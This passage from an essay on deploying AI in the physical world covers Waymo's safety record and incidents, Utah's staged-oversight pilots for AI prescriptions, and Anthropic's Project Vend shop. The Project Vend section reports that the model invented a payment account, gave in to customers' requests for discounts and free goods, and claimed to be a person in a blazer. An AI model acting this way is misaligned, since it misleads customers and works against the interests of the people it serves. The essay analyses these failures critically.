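Three serious crashes are so few that chance could have affected the result. By the usual calculation for rare events, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end. It is too early to give a precise figure for deaths alone.

Waymo ran this comparison itself, but it published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and other researchers can check the crash counts against public data. Without the correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human average. The choice of human drivers matters more, because that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo accepts that a comparison with such drivers would be useful but lacks mileage figures for them. The current comparison also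 doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

These crash rates are for cars driving within their service areas with remote helpers available. The same software might do much worse on a snowy mountain road without that help.

Crash counts also leave out some kinds of harm. In July 2026, US regulators said they had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that companies fix it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). A CNN investigation also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists (summarized in Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). If a stopped taxi delays a fire engine by two minutes, the delay doesn't count as a crash, and often nobody can tell how much harm it caused.

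### Acne treatments from a short list

Utah is testing a similar approach in medicine. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using an AI there to write initial prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Patients give their medical history and upload photographs of their faces in different lighting.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the limits. The AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as azelaic acid, and no pills. Fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Doctors' supervision then loosens in stages, with the patient numbers here coming from KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*:

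1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For roughly the next 500, doctors review prescriptions each week after the AI has issued them. To reach this stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and must not have missed any of the fixed rules.
3. After that, doctors check at least 10% of cases each month, along with every reported harm or disagreement.

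If a patient suffers serious harm at any stage, doctors go back to checking everything.

The limits keep most mistakes small and reversible, since a patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream. Weekly check-ins provide feedback, although some acne would have cleared up without treatment. The agreement rate replaces a reward, but it measures whether the AI decides as doctors do, and doctors can be wrong. A hundred patients are too few to detect rare failures. Even if all 100 should have triggered a fixed rule and the AI missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, and most patients won't trigger any. Some context will be missing whatever the rules are. For example, a patient may not know she is pregnant.

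The state is generally less willing to allow a test the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. Its pilots therefore exclude emergencies and unstable patients. Even if an AI worked perfectly in these pilots, we would learn very little about how well it could treat septic shock.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm. An earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, has drawn more criticism. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend it. The officials refused because a doctor was still checking every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

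In early results presented by the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and the AI tended to be too cautious. But TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found limited evidence from before the launch and a need for independent evaluation.

The state originally allowed Doctronic to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 for each group of medicines. This change is sensible because good decisions about one kind of drug are weak evidence that decisions about another will be good.

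### A shop without a short list

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, tried a much less restricted arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. They put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work for an hourly fee. Customers could ask for anything, and metal cubes became popular after one customer requested a tungsten cube.

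One might expect missing facts and late feedback to cause most of the trouble in an open-ended business. Anthropic's list of failures suggests otherwise:

| Failure | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Offered metal cubes for less than they cost, without doing any research | Missing facts, which it could have looked up |
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | A missing fact, which it made up |
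| Raised a price in response to demand only once | Partly absent feedback, since it never learned what customers would have paid |
| Passed up an offer of $100 for six soft drinks that cost $15 online | Neither |
| Kept charging $3 for a drink that was free from the fridge next to it, even after a customer pointed this out | Neither |
| Let customers talk it into discounts and free goods | Neither |
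| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Neither, since the feedback came but had no lasting effect |
| Claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer | Neither |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Anthropic suspects that the model gave discounts because its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the discounts did come from a reward, because training had favoured pleasing the person in the conversation over making a profit. But most of the failures were bad judgement by a model that had the facts it needed.

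For the next phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and changed the setup. A second AI, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, set goals and approved strategies. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the CEO's overall effect was mixed. The shop became profitable, according to The Decoder, but the models and the setup changed together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

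Even if an AI ran a shop flawlessly, we would learn little about how well it makes harder decisions. It can find out the same day that it sold a cube at a loss, but if it signed a five-year lease, it might never learn whether another site would have done better.

### The cases nobody planned for

Arranging the task still leaves some cases that nobody foresaw. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. A larger fleet meets such cases more often, even if its software gets no worse. If one occurs every 100,000 miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will meet 40 a week, and a fleet ten times as large will meet 400. On this view, physical AI still needs the ability, because in these cases facts are missing and nobody has prepared an answer.

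A common reply is that the system only has to recognize such a case and stop, which is easier than deciding what to do. A new nurse who doesn't know what a rash means can still fetch a doctor.

It is hard to recognize rare cases without raising many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 situations a self-driving car meets are strange, and the car stops for 90% of those but also for 1% of the ordinary ones. It will stop about 109 times, but only 9 of those stops will be necessary, and it will miss one strange case. A less sensitive alarm would stop the car less often but miss more strange cases.

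A Waymo seems to have missed such a case on November 6, 2026, when police were holding back traffic on a California freeway while others cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the car approached the stopped line, looked for a way around it and edged towards a gap near the patrol cars until officers closed it. The car could have defaulted to waiting, which would have been safe and correct, but it apparently didn't detect that the situation called for this.

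California banned Waymo from its freeways that month after a string of incidents. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide and issued a software recall to fix problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. So Waymo dealt with the unforeseen cases partly by restricting where its cars drive, which a taxi company can do while still offering a useful service.

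The claim that AI needs the ability is much stronger for general-purpose AI, because a general-purpose robot's tasks can't all be arranged to avoid it. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. Engineers can fit a valve that prevents scalding, but they can't prepare a safeguard for every request residents might make.

Calling for help won't be enough either unless the robot is extremely reliable. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that gets 99% of its movements right will make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. If it recognized every mistake in time and called for help, it would interrupt staff about every 14 minutes, day and night.

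### When stopping is dangerous

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends a request for a person to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a sudden spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets.

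A few helpers can serve many cars only if the cars seldom need help at the same time. Suppose 25 helpers serve 1,000 cars and each request takes a minute, so the helpers can answer 1,500 requests an hour. If each car needs help once every two hours, the helpers get 500 requests an hour and can easily keep up. If a blackout means each car needs help every ten minutes, they get 6,000 requests an hour, and the queue grows by 4,500 an hour.

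Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving them in a particular order, according to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. This is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. The disruption a car causes by stopping therefore depends on what the other cars are doing, which a single car may not be able to detect.

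Waymo paused its service that day, parked its cars and returned them to depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Both steps should help in the next blackout, but other emergencies may be different. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could be a hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire.

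An earthquake could make several of the arrangements fail at once. The map might be wrong because a road had collapsed, the car might be unable to contact a helper, and the nearest place to pull over might be under a damaged bridge. Planning for the worst case wouldn't determine what the car should do, because both stopping and driving on could end in disaster. The car would have to choose with little information, and even afterwards people might not know whether it had chosen well. Engineers can prepare for some emergencies, for example by programming cars to head for open ground, but only for those they anticipate.

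In other work, there may be no neutral action. A doctor who withholds a drug from a patient in septic shock has still made a treatment decision, which is one reason an acne pilot is much easier to make safe. If the factory's pump supplied cooling water to a furnace, switching it off could do more damage than letting it run, but the plant could at least install a spare. A care-home robot that becomes unsure halfway through lifting someone out of the bath can't let go, and if it freezes, the person is left hanging in its arms until help comes.
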